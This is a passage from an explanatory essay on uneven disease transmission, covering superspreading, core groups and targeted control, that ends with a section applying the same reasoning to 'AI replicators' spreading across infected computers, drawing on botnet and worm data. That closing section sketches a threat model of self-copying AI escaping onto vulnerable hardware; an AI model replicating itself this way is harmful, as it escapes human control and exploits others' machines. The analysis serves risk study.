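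Lloyd-Smith and colleagues assumed that ν follows a gamma distribution with mean R0 and dispersion parameter k. The CV² of ν is 1/k, so cases are more unequal when k is small and become alike as k grows very large. k is 1 if everyone infects others at the same rate and has the same chance of recovering each day, so that cases differ only in how long they stay infectious.

Chance adds further variation. Someone with a ν of 2 infects two people on average, but has a 14% chance of infecting nobody. The model therefore treats the actual number of infections as a Poisson variable, the standard description of independent random events, with mean ν. Averaged over all values of ν, this gives a negative binomial distribution with mean R0 and

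variance = R0 + R0²/k = R0(1 + R0/k).

The first term of the variance, R0, comes from chance, and the second, R0²/k, comes from differences between cases. The probability that a case infects nobody is (1 + R0/k)^(−k).

Before specific control measures began, 57 SARS cases in Singapore caused an average of 1.63 infections each, with a k of 0.16. The variance in infections per case is therefore about 18, compared with 1.63 if all cases had been alike. These values imply that 73% of cases had a ν below 1, while 6% had a ν above 8.

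### Eight diseases, and no general 20/80 rule

Lloyd-Smith and colleagues fitted the model to 12 data sets on eight diseases that spread by direct, non-sexual contact. The table shows six of their results, and the last column depends only on k.

| Outbreak | Average infections per case | k (90% interval) | Share of infections expected from the most infectious 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, Singapore, 2003 | 1.63 | 0.16 (0.11–0.64) | 88% |
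| Measles, United States, 1997–1999 | 0.63 | 0.23 (0.16–0.39) | 81% |
| Smallpox (severe form), Europe, 1958–1973 | 3.19 | 0.37 (0.26–0.69) | 71% |
| Monkeypox, Zaire, 1980–1984 | 0.32 | 0.58 (0.32–3.57) | 62% |
| Smallpox (mild form), England, 1966 | 1.60 | 0.65 (0.34–2.32) | 60% |
| Pneumonic plague, six outbreaks | 1.32 | 1.37 (0.88–3.53) | 47% |

The 20/80 rule does not hold for cases in general. The most infectious 20% cause 80% of infections only if k is about 0.24, and the estimates fall on both sides of that value. The measles estimate may also reflect vaccination more than measles itself. Most Americans were immune, so a case could cause many infections only in the few communities that were not.

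The negative binomial model fits the SARS data clearly better than a model in which all cases are alike or one in which k is 1. For monkeypox, plague and the mild form of smallpox, the model with k set to 1 fits slightly better once the comparison accounts for the negative binomial model's extra parameter. Differences in how long people stay infectious could therefore explain all the variation in those outbreaks.

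### Defining a superspreading event

Researchers had published at least four definitions of a superspreading event for SARS alone, all with arbitrary cut-offs. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues proposed one that works for any disease. It starts with an estimate of R for the population in question, taking any immunity into account. If all cases were alike and only chance made a difference, the number of people each case infects would follow a Poisson distribution with mean R. A superspreading event is any case that infects more people than the 99th percentile of this distribution.

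For SARS in Singapore, the 99th percentile is 5, so a patient who infected six or more people counts as a superspreader. If all cases had been alike, 0.7% of patients would have infected that many. Three of the 57 patients (5%) did, and the negative binomial model predicts 9%. In all eight data sets that Lloyd-Smith and colleagues checked, the share of superspreading events was within the range expected under the negative binomial model. In five of them, it was outside the range expected if all cases were alike.

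Because the cut-off depends on R, infecting four people can be a superspreading event for one disease and close to average for another. Up to 1% of cases will exceed the cut-off by luck even if all cases are alike, so one modest event is no evidence that cases differ. But some events are too large to be explained by luck. One measles case infected 84 people in a highly vaccinated school. Even if R there had been 20, which is a very high estimate, the probability of an average case infecting so many people would be about 4 in a million billion.

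### Why R0 stays the same

Suppose one person in ten would infect 20 others and the rest would infect nobody, an average of 2. If 100 people picked at random are infected, ten of them are superspreaders and cause 200 new cases. Superspreaders are no more likely than anyone else to catch the infection, so 20 of the 200 new cases are superspreaders, and they cause 400 more. The number of cases doubles in each generation, as it would if every case infected two people.

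If the same one in ten were also five times as likely to catch the infection, they would make up 36% of new cases and R0 would be 7.1. In the formula for R0, the covariance between exposure and infectiousness is positive in this second population and zero in the first.

We cannot distinguish these situations from an estimate of k. In the two-group model of gonorrhea, a sixth of early cases are core members with a ν of 5 and the rest have a ν of 0.5, so the CV² among cases is 1.8. An investigator who traced enough of these cases would estimate k at about 0.56, close to the value for monkeypox. Yet in that model, variation more than doubles R0, from 0.59 to 1.25. To find out whether variation has raised R0, investigators need data on who is likely to catch the infection, which lists of how many people each case infected do not include.

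### The odds of taking off

Variation in infectiousness alone does change the chance that an outbreak starts. Let q be the probability that the chain of infections from one imported case dies out. For this to happen, the chains started by everyone that case infects must die out too. If the case infects j people, the probability of that is q^j, and averaging over the negative binomial distribution gives

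q = (1 + (R0/k)(1 − q))^(−k).

One solution is always q = 1. If R0 is above 1 there is also a smaller solution, which is the actual probability. When all cases are alike, the right-hand side becomes exp(−R0(1 − q)). For an R0 of 3, the results are:

| Variation between cases | Chance that the first case infects nobody | Chance that the outbreak dies out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| k = 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
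| k = 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

With as much variation as in SARS, about three quarters of introductions fail, most of them at the first step.

The outbreaks that survive are larger than average. With an R0 of 3, the fifth generation has 3⁵, or 243, cases on average at any k. If three quarters of the outbreaks have ended by then, the others must average about 1,000 new cases. If all cases were alike, the surviving outbreaks would average about 260.

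A high failure rate gives little protection against repeated introductions. The probability that ten separate introductions all die out is 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%, so at least one takes off about 94% of the time, the same chance as for a single introduction when all cases are alike. This assumes that the introductions are independent, whereas ten infected travellers who all go into the same quarantine hotel are closer to one introduction than to ten.

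Health authorities faced this question in 2026, after a cluster of Andes virus infections on a cruise ship carrying people from 23 countries. Andes virus is a hantavirus that can spread between people. Marziano, De Bellis and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)*, used data from a 2018–2019 outbreak in Argentina, in which R0 was 2.12, and estimated k at 0.316. They found that more than 70% of single introductions would die out within four months even if nobody isolated the cases. If all cases were alike, the equation for q would give 17%.

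Both parameters come from one small outbreak, so they are very uncertain. Marziano and colleagues also considered only one introduction at a time, while a ship can send infected passengers to several countries. If five passengers started separate chains and nobody intervened, the chance that all five chains would die out would be about 18%.

### Superspreaders and core members

A superspreader infects many people during one infection, whereas a core member is unusually likely both to catch infections and to pass them on. A person can be either, both or neither.

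A superspreader can be someone outside the core group. For example, a patient might shed an unusually large amount of virus because they happen to have a second infection at the same time. They may infect dozens of people, but they were no more likely than anyone else to catch the virus and may infect nobody the next time they have it.

Crowding can produce either superspreading or a core group, depending on whether the same people keep meeting. If someone with an ordinary infection infects 30 guests at a packed wedding, their ν is high because of the wedding. The guests then return to their usual lives, and most will infect few others. But if the same people crowd into the same bar every week, those who catch the infection there will also pass it on there, so the regulars can form a core even if none of them sheds much virus.

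A shop worker who meets hundreds of customers but stays at home at the first symptom is highly exposed yet infects few people, and so is neither a superspreader nor a core member. If the infection spreads before symptoms appear, however, the same worker could be both.

A sex worker who has many clients and does not use condoms is a core member, because they are likely to catch gonorrhea often and pass it on each time. Many of their infections would also be superspreading events. In the two-group model at its steady state, R is 1 and the 99th percentile is 4, so an infection counts as a superspreading event if it is passed to at least five people. Infected core members cause 4.6 infections on average, and with Poisson variation about half of them would reach five. A sex worker who uses condoms and is tested frequently may be neither a core member nor a superspreader, even with as many clients.

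Superspreading can also begin to resemble a core if superspreaders tend to infect people who will be superspreaders themselves. Silva de Leonardi and Dalziel (2025), in *Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading*, extended the negative binomial model in this way. If m is the average ν in the host population, a new case's expected ν is m plus a fraction δ of the difference between its infector's ν and m. When δ is 0, this is the original model. When m is below 1, they found that an epidemic is still possible if δ is greater than

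(1 − m)/(1 − m + 1/k).

If m is 0.9, a δ of 0.09 is enough when k is 1, and 0.016 is enough when k is 0.16. So when cases are very unequal, even a slight resemblance between infector and infected can raise the long-run growth factor above 1. The population average of ν is then no longer R0, if R0 means that growth factor, for the same reason as in a population with a core.

Silva de Leonardi and Dalziel estimated δ from 47 records of who infected whom, covering 13 pathogens, and found a median of 0.126. They concluded that such correlation is common. But half of the records had 32 cases or fewer, and chance alone should produce some negative estimates in samples this small. There were none, probably because the method excludes them. If so, the estimates would be above zero on average even without any real correlation.

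### Estimates for COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some countries had imported cases but little local spread, which suggested that many introductions died out. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* (2020) used the outbreak sizes in different countries to estimate k at about 0.1 if R0 was 2.5, so about 10% of cases caused 80% of infections. *Low dispersion in the infectiousness of COVID-19 cases implies difficulty in control* (2020) estimated k at 0.70 from 9,120 confirmed cases in China. With an R0 of 2.5, a single introduction would die out 86% of the time on the first estimate and 48% on the second.

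Most later estimates fall between these two. In *Superspreading, overdispersion and their implications in the SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) pandemic* (2023), Wegehaupt, Endo and Vassall reviewed 28 studies with estimates of k from 0.04 to 2.97. The median was 0.31, and a weighted average was 0.41 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.60). The highest estimate is suspect because the review also lists the same study as finding that 5–10% of cases caused 80% of infections, which would be impossible with a k of 2.97.

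In *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2*, McKee, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead combined data on 9,883 individual cases, almost all from 2020. Of these, 67% infected nobody, 17% infected one person, and 3% infected more than five. They estimated k at 0.27 and calculated that the top 17% of cases caused 80% of infections. Some of this concentration is due to chance. The average case infected 0.88 others, and at that average, 41% of cases would cause 80% of infections even if all had the same ν.

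*A Bayesian modelling framework with model comparison for epidemics with super-spreading* (2025) estimates k for two outbreaks in New Zealand using only the number of new cases over time. The results, 0.32 and 0.41, are reassuringly close to an earlier estimate of 0.29 from contact tracing there.

However, there may be no single correct value. *Replicating superspreader dynamics with compartmental models* compares 16 sets of outbreak data and finds values of k from 0.03 for MERS, another coronavirus disease, to 0.85 for one set of COVID-19 cases. Estimates for SARS were fairly consistent between outbreaks, but those for COVID-19 varied widely. Populations differ in immunity, habits and restrictions, which all affect ν.

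### Nipah and trachoma

Recent estimates for other pathogens vary even more widely. Nipah virus passes from bats to people and sometimes between people. *Transmission dynamics of Nipah virus in Bangladesh and India, 2001–2026* (Kim, Mogasale and colleagues, 2026) estimates R at 0.43 and k at 0.04 from 323 cases in 67 outbreaks. These values imply that 91% of cases infect nobody, but one patient in India infected nine others.

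Trachoma is at the other extreme. *Dynamics of trachoma infection in West Africa* (2026) reports a k of 1.81 in one village and 1.61 in another, so infections are spread fairly evenly across cases. These values come from simulations with a fitted model, not from tracing who infected whom, so they leave out any differences between people that the model doesn't include.

### What outbreak data miss

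Investigators never find every infection, but this does not always distort their estimate of k. According to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter*, if investigators miss each new infection with the same probability, their estimate of the average falls but their estimate of k is not systematically affected. If they tend to overlook cases that infected nobody, they overestimate k, which makes transmission look more even than it is.

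One remedy is to use only cases that infected at least one person and to infer from the model how many cases infected no one. *Inferencing superspreading potential using zero-truncated negative binomial model* (2021) does this and estimates a k of 0.37 for mainland China in early 2020, about half the estimate of 0.70 for the same period. Discarding so many cases makes the estimates less precise, and the method still depends on accurate counts of how many people the remaining cases infected.

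Investigators also find some kinds of contact more easily than others. People can name everyone in their household, for example, but not everyone on their bus. *Accuracy of Inferences About the Reproductive Number and Superspreading Potential of SARS-CoV-2* used a simulated epidemic to test the effect of finding household contacts more often than others. Tracers who do this are likely to underestimate both R0 and the amount of superspreading, and may wrongly conclude that no superspreading occurs.

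Other biases make transmission look less even than it is. In India, health workers noticed many Nipah outbreaks only once they were large or severe, which Kim and colleagues warn may have inflated the estimated variation between cases. But when they added 137 Bangladeshi cases that had no outbreak reports, and assumed that none had infected anyone, k in Bangladesh fell from 0.05 to 0.03, so missing cases could also have hidden some of the variation.

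Control measures change k as well. Lockdowns prevent large gatherings, so data from a lockdown cannot show how much superspreading would occur without one. Wegehaupt and colleagues found two studies on the effect of restrictions, one reporting that k rose afterwards and the other that it fell.

### People or settings?

Researchers disagree about whether superspreading is mainly due to unusually infectious people or to the situations ordinary people are in while infectious. Outbreak data rarely distinguish the two explanations, because every event involves both a person and a setting. The two largest events in the review by McKee and colleagues involved a lecturer who infected 81 of 104 contacts and a fitness instructor who infected 101 of 300. Both men worked with groups, but they may also have shed a lot of virus.

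In the same review, superspreaders had 79 contacts on average and other cases had 36, but the amount of virus in their test samples did not differ significantly. These results seem to favour settings over the amount of virus as the explanation for superspreading, but the studies reported the number of contacts for only 6% of cases and the amount of virus for 2%.

The risk per contact is a poor guide to where superspreading happens. McKee and colleagues found that 25–35% of people exposed in households, in nursing homes and on cruise ships caught the virus, compared with 11% in schools. But someone who lives with three others can infect at most three people at home. In a study from Hunan province in China, k was 0.72 within households and 0.14 in the wider community, where most cases infected nobody and a few infected many.

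Quilty, Chapman and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the drivers of heterogeneity in SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, tried to separate the two explanations with a model. They simulated 10,000 infections, each with its own rise and fall in viral load, and gave each person the contacts reported by a participant in a British survey. They compared versions in which everyone had the same rise and fall in viral load with versions in which everyone had similar numbers of contacts. Differences in contacts were the main cause of unequal transmission in the model.

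Their model has limitations that affect both sides of the dispute. In the model, the chance of infection depends on viral load and how long a contact lasts, but not on ventilation or crowding, which also affect how dangerous a setting is. *Heterogeneity of Airborne Virus Transmission in the Built Environment*, a 2026 review, notes that researchers still cannot predict with certainty whether people who share a room with an infected person will catch the virus. The pre-pandemic survey covered only one day, so it may exaggerate lasting differences in people's contacts.

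Nipah spread between people in very different settings in India and Bangladesh, although k was similarly low in both. In India, 93% of the people who caught it from another person did so in hospital, compared with 7% in Bangladesh.

If Quilty and colleagues are right that the same people have many contacts week after week, some of the variation recorded as superspreading does raise R0.

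## Aiming control at the core: predictions and trials

If a few hosts contribute most of R0, a programme that protects or cures those hosts should need much less effort than one that treats everybody alike. According to Woolhouse and colleagues, when hosts are unequal, a programme that picks them at random must cover more of them to eliminate an infection than it would in a uniform population, while one that can pick the hosts who contribute most needs to cover fewer.

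Their data on malaria in Tanzania, where uneven biting multiplied R0 by 3.7, illustrate this. Suppose R0 would be 1.3 if mosquitoes bit everyone equally. Taking 23% of people out of transmission would then stop malaria. Uneven biting would raise R0 to 4.8, and a programme that picked people at random would have to cover 79% of them. But the fifth of households with the most mosquitoes contribute more than 80% of R0, so covering those households alone would bring R below 1.

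Woolhouse and colleagues also warned that a programme that misses part of the core will achieve much less than expected. If the top fifth of households contribute exactly 80% of R0 and the programme reaches three quarters of them, R is still 1.9. If it reaches only the other 80% of households, R is 3.8.

A similar prediction applies when cases differ in infectiousness. In simulations for a 2005 study of superspreading, Lloyd-Smith and colleagues found that aiming half of all control effort at the most infectious 20% of cases was up to three times as effective as random control. For SARS in Singapore, where R0 was 1.63, those 20% would cause about 88% of infections. Isolating a fifth of all cases before they infect anyone lowers R to 1.30 if the cases are chosen at random, and to 0.89 if half of them come from the most infectious 20%. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and Getz noted that, for SARS, the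 most infectious cases are difficult to recognize in advance.

### Past infection as a marker

Gonorrhea is easier in this respect because core members keep catching it, so a clinic can reach many of them by concentrating on people it has just treated. *Modeling Gonorrhea in a Population with a Core Group* compares this approach with random testing and random vaccination in the two-group model, where the core is 2% of the population. No gonorrhea vaccine existed, so Hethcote and Yorke assumed one that gave six months of immunity.

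| Strategy | People reached each year, as a share of the population | Fall in new cases | Cases prevented per person tested or immunized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test people at random | 50% | 13.9% | 0.17 |
| Retest half of treated patients a few weeks later | 23% | 25.3% | 0.67 |
| Immunize people at random | 5% | 12.4% | 1.5 |
| Immunize a fifth of patients after treatment | 5% | 59.4% | 7.3 |

Random testing takes 5.8 tests to prevent one case, and retesting takes 1.5. Retested patients are only a little more likely to be infected than people tested at random (5.1% against 3.5%), so most of the advantage must come from which infected people retesting finds. In the model's steady state, core members account for about 54% of the infections found by retesting and 14% of those found by random testing. Finding one infection through retesting prevents about 13 others, including later cases in the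 same chain, compared with about 5 through random testing.

Vaccination after treatment is about five times as effective per person as vaccination at random, but it only protects people who have already had gonorrhea, a limit that the table doesn't show. When the infection is rare, hardly anyone qualifies for the vaccine, so R0 stays at 1.25. The model's equations imply that steady prevalence falls by a factor of 1 + fr/d, where f is the share of patients who become immune, r is how long immunity lasts and d is how long an infection lasts. Immunizing every patient would therefore cut cases by 88% but never eliminate gonorrhea. Random vaccination could eliminate it, though half the population would have to become immune every year.

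### The American change of policy in 1975

Mass testing of women in the United States had rested on the assumption that every infection mattered about equally. In 1975 the country added retesting. Clinics asked patients to come back a week after treatment to check that it had worked, and again after four to six weeks to look for a new infection. If either test was positive, staff made special efforts to bring in the patient's partners. The director of the federal programme described the aim as moving resources from routine screening to people with recent reinfections.

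The second test found gonorrhea in 5–20% of the patients who returned to clinics. Indiana had considered dropping the test to save laboratory costs, until officials noticed that more than 5–6% of results were positive and that almost none of these were due to failed treatment. The patients had been reinfected within weeks. Indiana shifted resources towards retesting in 1976. Results varied elsewhere, and clinics continued retesting where they found it useful.

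These results confirm that testing recent patients is a good way to find infections, but they don't show how many cases retesting prevented. Reported gonorrhea stopped rising after 1975, but mass testing continued, and because the change of strategy was national, no region kept the old strategy for comparison.

### Tracing backwards

Another way to find the core is to ask patients who infected them. In the two-group model, 60% of the infectors found this way are core members, which is the share of infections that the core causes. If clinics instead trace the people a patient may have infected, 13% of the infected people they find are core members, which is the core's share of all cases. Finding and curing infectors equal in number to 1% of new cases lowers incidence by 11.0%, compared with 5.1% for finding and curing the same number of people whom patients have infected.

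*Modeling Gonorrhea in a Population Divided into Eight Groups* repeats the comparison with separate groups for men and women, for more and less active people, and for infections with and without symptoms. These are the results for finding infected women with the first of its six sets of assumptions:

| How clinics find infected women | Share who are very active | Share without symptoms | Cases prevented per woman cured |
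|---|---|---|---|
| Testing women at random | 20% | 93% | 6.5 |
| Tracing women whom male patients may have infected | 23% | 57% | 4.5 |
| Tracing women who infected male patients | 71% | 91% | 16.3 |

Women without symptoms matter because they stay infectious for longer. Random testing finds many of them but few very active women, tracing forwards is not especially good at finding either group, and tracing backwards finds both. The methods ranked in the same order under all six sets of assumptions, although the size of the advantage varied. If everyone had the same level of activity and duration of infection, the choice of method would make no difference.

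The calculation assumes that patients can say who infected them. Hethcote and Yorke had only anecdotal evidence that patients usually can. They also pointed out that a clinic that traces only a patient's most recent partners might consistently miss the infector.

The same reasoning applies to superspreading. Someone who infects ten people is ten times as likely to be named as a source as someone who infects one. The infector of a randomly chosen case therefore has an expected ν of R0(1 + 1/k), where k is the dispersion parameter. For SARS in Singapore that is 11.8, compared with 1.63 for the average case. If the source is no longer infectious when investigators find them, the benefit comes from finding the other people they infected. A person found to be the source of a gonorrhea case who has no symptoms is often still infectious, so curing them also prevents new infections directly.

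### Vaccinating the people others name

Tracing backwards needs a known case. In 2003 Reuven Cohen and colleagues proposed a method that can be used before an outbreak, which involves picking people at random, asking each to name a contact, and vaccinating the contact. People with many contacts are more likely to be named. If 80% of people in a network have two contacts and 20% have twelve, a person picked at random has a 20% chance of having twelve, but a randomly chosen contact of that person has a 60% chance. The method doesn't require counting anyone's contacts, but it does depend on people naming contacts more or less at random and on their willingness to name any, which is doubtful for sexual partners.

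Ring vaccination means vaccinating the people around a known case. In a trial in Guinea in 2015, researchers vaccinated the contacts of Ebola patients, and the contacts of those contacts, either immediately or three weeks later. Among those vaccinated immediately, nobody developed Ebola from the tenth day on, while 16 people in the delayed rings did. This was strong evidence that the vaccine worked. But both groups were vaccinated in rings, so the trial could not show whether ring vaccination prevents more cases per dose than random vaccination.

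### HIV and the sex trade in Thailand

Thailand's campaign against HIV is the best-known attempt to control an infection by focusing on commercial sex. From 1991 the government required condoms in brothels throughout the country. Officials supplied them free and could close brothels that did not comply. To find those brothels, clinics asked men with sexually transmitted infections where they had paid for sex, tracing the infections backwards to a place.

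Hanenberg and colleagues reported in 1994 that condom use in commercial sex had risen from 14% to 94% between 1989 and 1993. Over the same years, the number of men treated for the five main sexually transmitted infections at government clinics fell by 79%. Nelson and colleagues found that HIV prevalence among young army conscripts in northern Thailand fell from 10–12% in the early 1990s to 6.7% in 1995.

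The core theory predicts such a large fall across several infections when transmission drops in the most active part of a network. However, the programme had no control group, and it coincided with a national publicity campaign about AIDS. The share of conscripts who had paid for sex also fell, from 81% in 1991 to 64% in 1995. The figures are good evidence that safer commercial sex reduced HIV, but they cannot separate the effect of the brothel rule from that of fear of AIDS.

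The core was comparatively easy to find in Thailand because brothels have fixed locations. The programme could change what happened there without identifying the clients with the most partners.

### Malaria hotspots in Kenya

A malaria hotspot is a small area with more transmission than its surroundings. If hotspots supply infection to the places around them, treating the hotspots should protect those places too. *The Impact of Hotspot-Targeted Interventions on Malaria Transmission in Rachuonyo South District* (Bousema, Stresman and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomized trial of this prediction in the highlands of western Kenya.

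The researchers surveyed 17,503 people in an area of 100 square kilometres and located 27 malaria hotspots by testing blood for antibodies. They chose ten hotspots that were far enough apart and randomly assigned five to receive intensive control. In those five, teams treated standing water every week to kill mosquito larvae, gave out one insecticide-treated net for every two people, and sprayed houses with insecticide. They also tested children and people with fever, and if anyone in a family compound had malaria, they offered drugs to everyone living there. Coverage was above 87% for every measure. The other five hotspots received Kenya's standard malaria control.

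Nets and spraying in the hotspots did not interrupt transmission inside or outside them, although a simulation before the trial had suggested they might do so within one season. In the zones up to 500 metres outside the hotspots, the researchers detected no effect on the share of people carrying parasites. Inside the hotspots, the share fell by an average of 10.2% after eight weeks (95% interval −1.3% to 21.7%). That fall was statistically significant only after adjustment for other differences, and there was no significant effect by 16 weeks.

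Bousema and colleagues concluded that malaria may not spread mainly from hotspots to their surroundings, and that places with widespread transmission may currently do better with community-wide control. Homes in the study area were scattered across the hills, so they thought targeting hotspots might work better in compact villages.

The hotspots may also have differed too little from their surroundings for targeting to achieve much. In the comparison areas, traps caught an average of 0.90 malaria mosquitoes inside the hotspots and 0.50 outside, a ratio of 1.8. If a fifth of people lived in such hotspots, and contributions to R0 rise with the square of exposure, the hotspots would contribute about 45% of R0, far below the 80% on which the case for targeting is based.

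The trial is a weaker test of the theory than its design suggests, because the extra measures did not visibly reduce the number of mosquitoes. Traps in the treated hotspots caught an average of 1.14 mosquitoes, slightly more than traps in the untreated ones. The comparison areas also had annual spraying, and most young children in the district already had nets. The trial was large enough to detect a fall in prevalence from 15% to 5% outside the hotspots, but not a small fall, and it lasted only one season. The trial still counts against the expectation that a single intensive campaign in a hotspot will protect people living nearby.

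### England's gonorrhoea vaccine

England now has a programme close to the one Hethcote and Yorke imagined. Clinics began offering a vaccine against gonorrhea on 4 August 2025, according to *NHS begins rollout of world-first gonorrhoea vaccine programme*. The vaccine, 4CMenB, was developed against meningococcal B disease, which is caused by a close relative of the gonorrhea bacterium. The programme is mainly for gay and bisexual men who have had several recent partners or a bacterial sexually transmitted infection.

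JCVI (2023), the committee that advises the British government on vaccines, considered models of four ways to choose whom to vaccinate. Offering the vaccine only to men diagnosed with gonorrhea used the fewest doses. Adding men who reported many partners prevented almost as many cases as vaccinating every man who came to a clinic, with far fewer doses. *Cost-effectiveness of 4CMenB Vaccination Against Gonorrhea* estimates that vaccinating both groups would save £7.6 million over ten years, compared with £3.4 million for vaccination on diagnosis alone. Vaccinating only on diagnosis misses members of the core who have not yet caught gonorrhea or have not been diagnosed.

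All these estimates depend on the vaccine working. Observational studies had found 33–47% less gonorrhea among vaccinated people. But *National gonorrhoea vaccination programme using 4CMenB vaccine* (2026) reports that GoGoVax, an Australian trial that gave 587 gay and bisexual men either the vaccine or a placebo, found 48 cases per 100 men per year in both groups. JCVI reviewed the trial in June 2026 and advised no change to Britain's programme, according to the Science Media Centre's *Expert reaction to an RCT of the meningococcal B vaccine*. When a journal published the results in July, one of the trial's leaders said in the Kirby Institute's *Meningococcal B vaccine ineffective in gonorrhoea prevention* that Britain might need to reconsider the programme.

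About 90% of the men in GoGoVax had had gonorrhea before, which the researchers suggested might make them less responsive to the vaccine. If so, using past infection to find the core would also select the people whom the vaccine protects least. In Hethcote and Yorke's model, vaccination after treatment would lose its fivefold advantage if the vaccine were only about a fifth as effective in recent patients as in other people. Alternatively, the vaccine may protect nobody, and the observational studies may have compared groups that differed in other ways. Trials in women and in people at lower risk should help decide between these explanations.

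British health officials argue that a vaccine with low efficacy can still reduce gonorrhea in the population, an effect that a trial of individual protection does not measure. They are right, because small reductions in risk add up along chains of infection. But a vaccine that doesn't make people less likely to catch gonorrhea can protect others only if it makes infected people less infectious or shortens their infections, and there is no evidence yet that 4CMenB does either.

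Clinics gave 36,090 first doses and 13,720 second doses of the vaccine between August and December 2025, according to the *Sexually transmitted infections quarterly report, England, June 2026* (2026). The true totals are higher because some clinics had not reported. Diagnoses among gay and bisexual men fell from 9,778 in the third quarter of 2025 to 8,570 in the fourth. *STIs fall with syphilis among gay and bisexual men lowest* (2026) suggests that part of the decline in 2025 may reflect new preventive measures. But diagnoses had been falling since the spring of 2023, and clinics introduced a preventive antibiotic, taken after sex, in the same summer as the vaccine. No one has yet estimated how many cases the vaccination programme has prevented.

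### Cost, stigma and replacement

Targeting saves money only if finding the right people costs less than the effort it spares. Hethcote and Yorke estimated that clinics had to test about 50 women to find one infection that they would otherwise have missed. By the figures in their eight-group model, a woman found by backward tracing prevents 2.5 times as many cases as one found by testing, so tracing is worthwhile if finding her costs less than 125 tests. It could cost more than that, because tracing takes hours of skilled work, while an extra test for someone already at a clinic is cheap. Woolhouse and colleagues complained in 1997 that public health research lacked such comparisons of cost and effect.

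A programme that singles people out can also drive them away from care. Sex workers already face social and legal obstacles to medical care, and a programme that exposes them to shame or arrest adds to them. In the two-group model, if core members delay treatment and their infections last 30 days instead of 25, R0 rises from 1.25 to 1.42. New cases in the whole population rise by about a third, even though only 2% of people have changed their behaviour.

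A programme's effect depends just as much on what happens to the contacts of the people it reaches, so protecting core members where they are can succeed when removing them fails or makes matters worse. Making 30% of the core immune brings R down to 1, because some of their partners' encounters are then with people who cannot catch or transmit gonorrhea. If the authorities instead remove the same 30%, for example by arresting them, and all their encounters disappear, the effect is the same as immunizing them. But if their partners find others, so that everyone who remains has as many encounters as before, R0 is 1.05 and the infection still spreads. If newcomers take the places of those removed, R0 returns to 1.25. If the remaining core members take over the encounters of those removed, each has a contact number of 7.1 and R0 rises to 1.61.

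Even a successful programme can't stop if infection can return from elsewhere. Hethcote and Yorke noted that vaccination would have to continue indefinitely to prevent an outbreak from an imported case. If gonorrhea returned to the two-group population after control had ended and immunity had worn off, an outbreak that took hold would double about every ten weeks. Small targets are especially exposed to reinfection because much of their contact is with people outside the programme. Reinfection from the surrounding area is one possible reason the benefit inside the Kenyan hotspots faded within 16 weeks.

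## Unequal computers: how concentrated malware infection and AI-capable hardware are

A small group of computers could act as a core for AI replicators only if the same machines were easy to infect, good at infecting others and powerful enough to run an AI model. Researchers have measured each of these traits, but in different machines. Counts of infected machines come mostly from home networks. Measurements of spreading speed come mainly from worms of the early 2000s, programs that copied themselves between computers over the internet. Surveys of AI hardware cover data centres and servers that their owners left open to the internet.

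### Where the infected machines are

Most spam in the 2000s came from botnets, which are networks of infected machines that criminals control remotely, so the sources of spam give a rough idea of where infected machines were. In *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010) analysed 138 million IP addresses that had contacted a spam trap, an internet domain that exists only to catch spam. In 2008, ten internet providers had about 30% of these addresses and fifty had more than half, although thousands of companies sell internet access.

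Much of this concentration reflects the size of the providers. A provider with 20 million customers will have more infected machines than one with 20,000, even if every customer runs the same risk. But providers of similar size also differed about a hundredfold in infections, and the differences lasted. In every year from 2005 to 2008, the same 28 providers were among the 50 with the most infections per customer.

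The coefficient of variation between providers was well above 1, but it should not be used in the formula for R0. Using it would count each provider as a single host, and it measures variation in how many machines were infected, not in how many others they went on to infect.

Mirai, a botnet of poorly secured home routers, security cameras and video recorders, gives a clearer picture of exposure. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) located its infections on 21 September 2016. The ten most infected networks had 44.3% of them, and the top hundred had 78.6%. Network size explains less here, since only three of those ten were among the world's hundred largest networks. The table compares each country's share of infections with its share of all devices that offered the kind of remote login Mirai used.

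| Country | Share of devices with remote login | Share of Mirai infections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 1.7% | 14.0% | 8.2 |
| Vietnam | 1.8% | 12.5% | 6.9 |
| Brazil | 7.9% | 15.0% | 1.9 |
| South Korea | 7.9% | 6.0% | 0.8 |
| China | 22.5% | 6.5% | 0.3 |

The ratio roughly measures how exposed a device was compared with the average device. By this measure, a device in Colombia was 28 times as exposed as one in China. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to which manufacturers sold their products in each country.

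The measure is rough because prevalence also depends on how long infections last. Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the device as vulnerable as before, so Mirai, like gonorrhea, could infect the same host repeatedly. Providers can differ widely in how quickly they help customers clean up. Van Eeten and colleagues mention one provider with over four million customers that contacted about 1,000 of them a month about infections. If only 1% of its customers had an infected machine, over 40,000 customers would be affected.

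In *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) followed Mirai and its variants at 342 internet providers from 2016 to 2020. Customer numbers explained 55% of the variance in infections, but infections at providers of similar size still differed by up to a thousandfold. The quarter of providers that had done most to reduce other IoT malware had Mirai infection rates 48% lower than the quarter that had done least. Closing off the services Mirai spread through had no significant effect. Differences between providers may therefore depend more on how long infections last than on how easily devices catch them, although providers that clean up well probably differ in other ways too.

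Botnets still run mainly on cheap consumer devices. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026) lists routers, video recorders, cameras and, more recently, Android devices. In March 2026, US authorities took down the control servers of several such botnets. The number of devices taking part in attacks each day nevertheless rose from about 1 million to 8–9 million, according to the network company Nokia.

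### Which machines did the spreading

A map of infected machines doesn't show which of them infected the others, but researchers could estimate how fast machines infected with the Slammer worm spread it. On 25 January 2003, Slammer infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that each infected machine sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. The average was about 4,000 copies a second, and the highest directly observed rate was 26,000.

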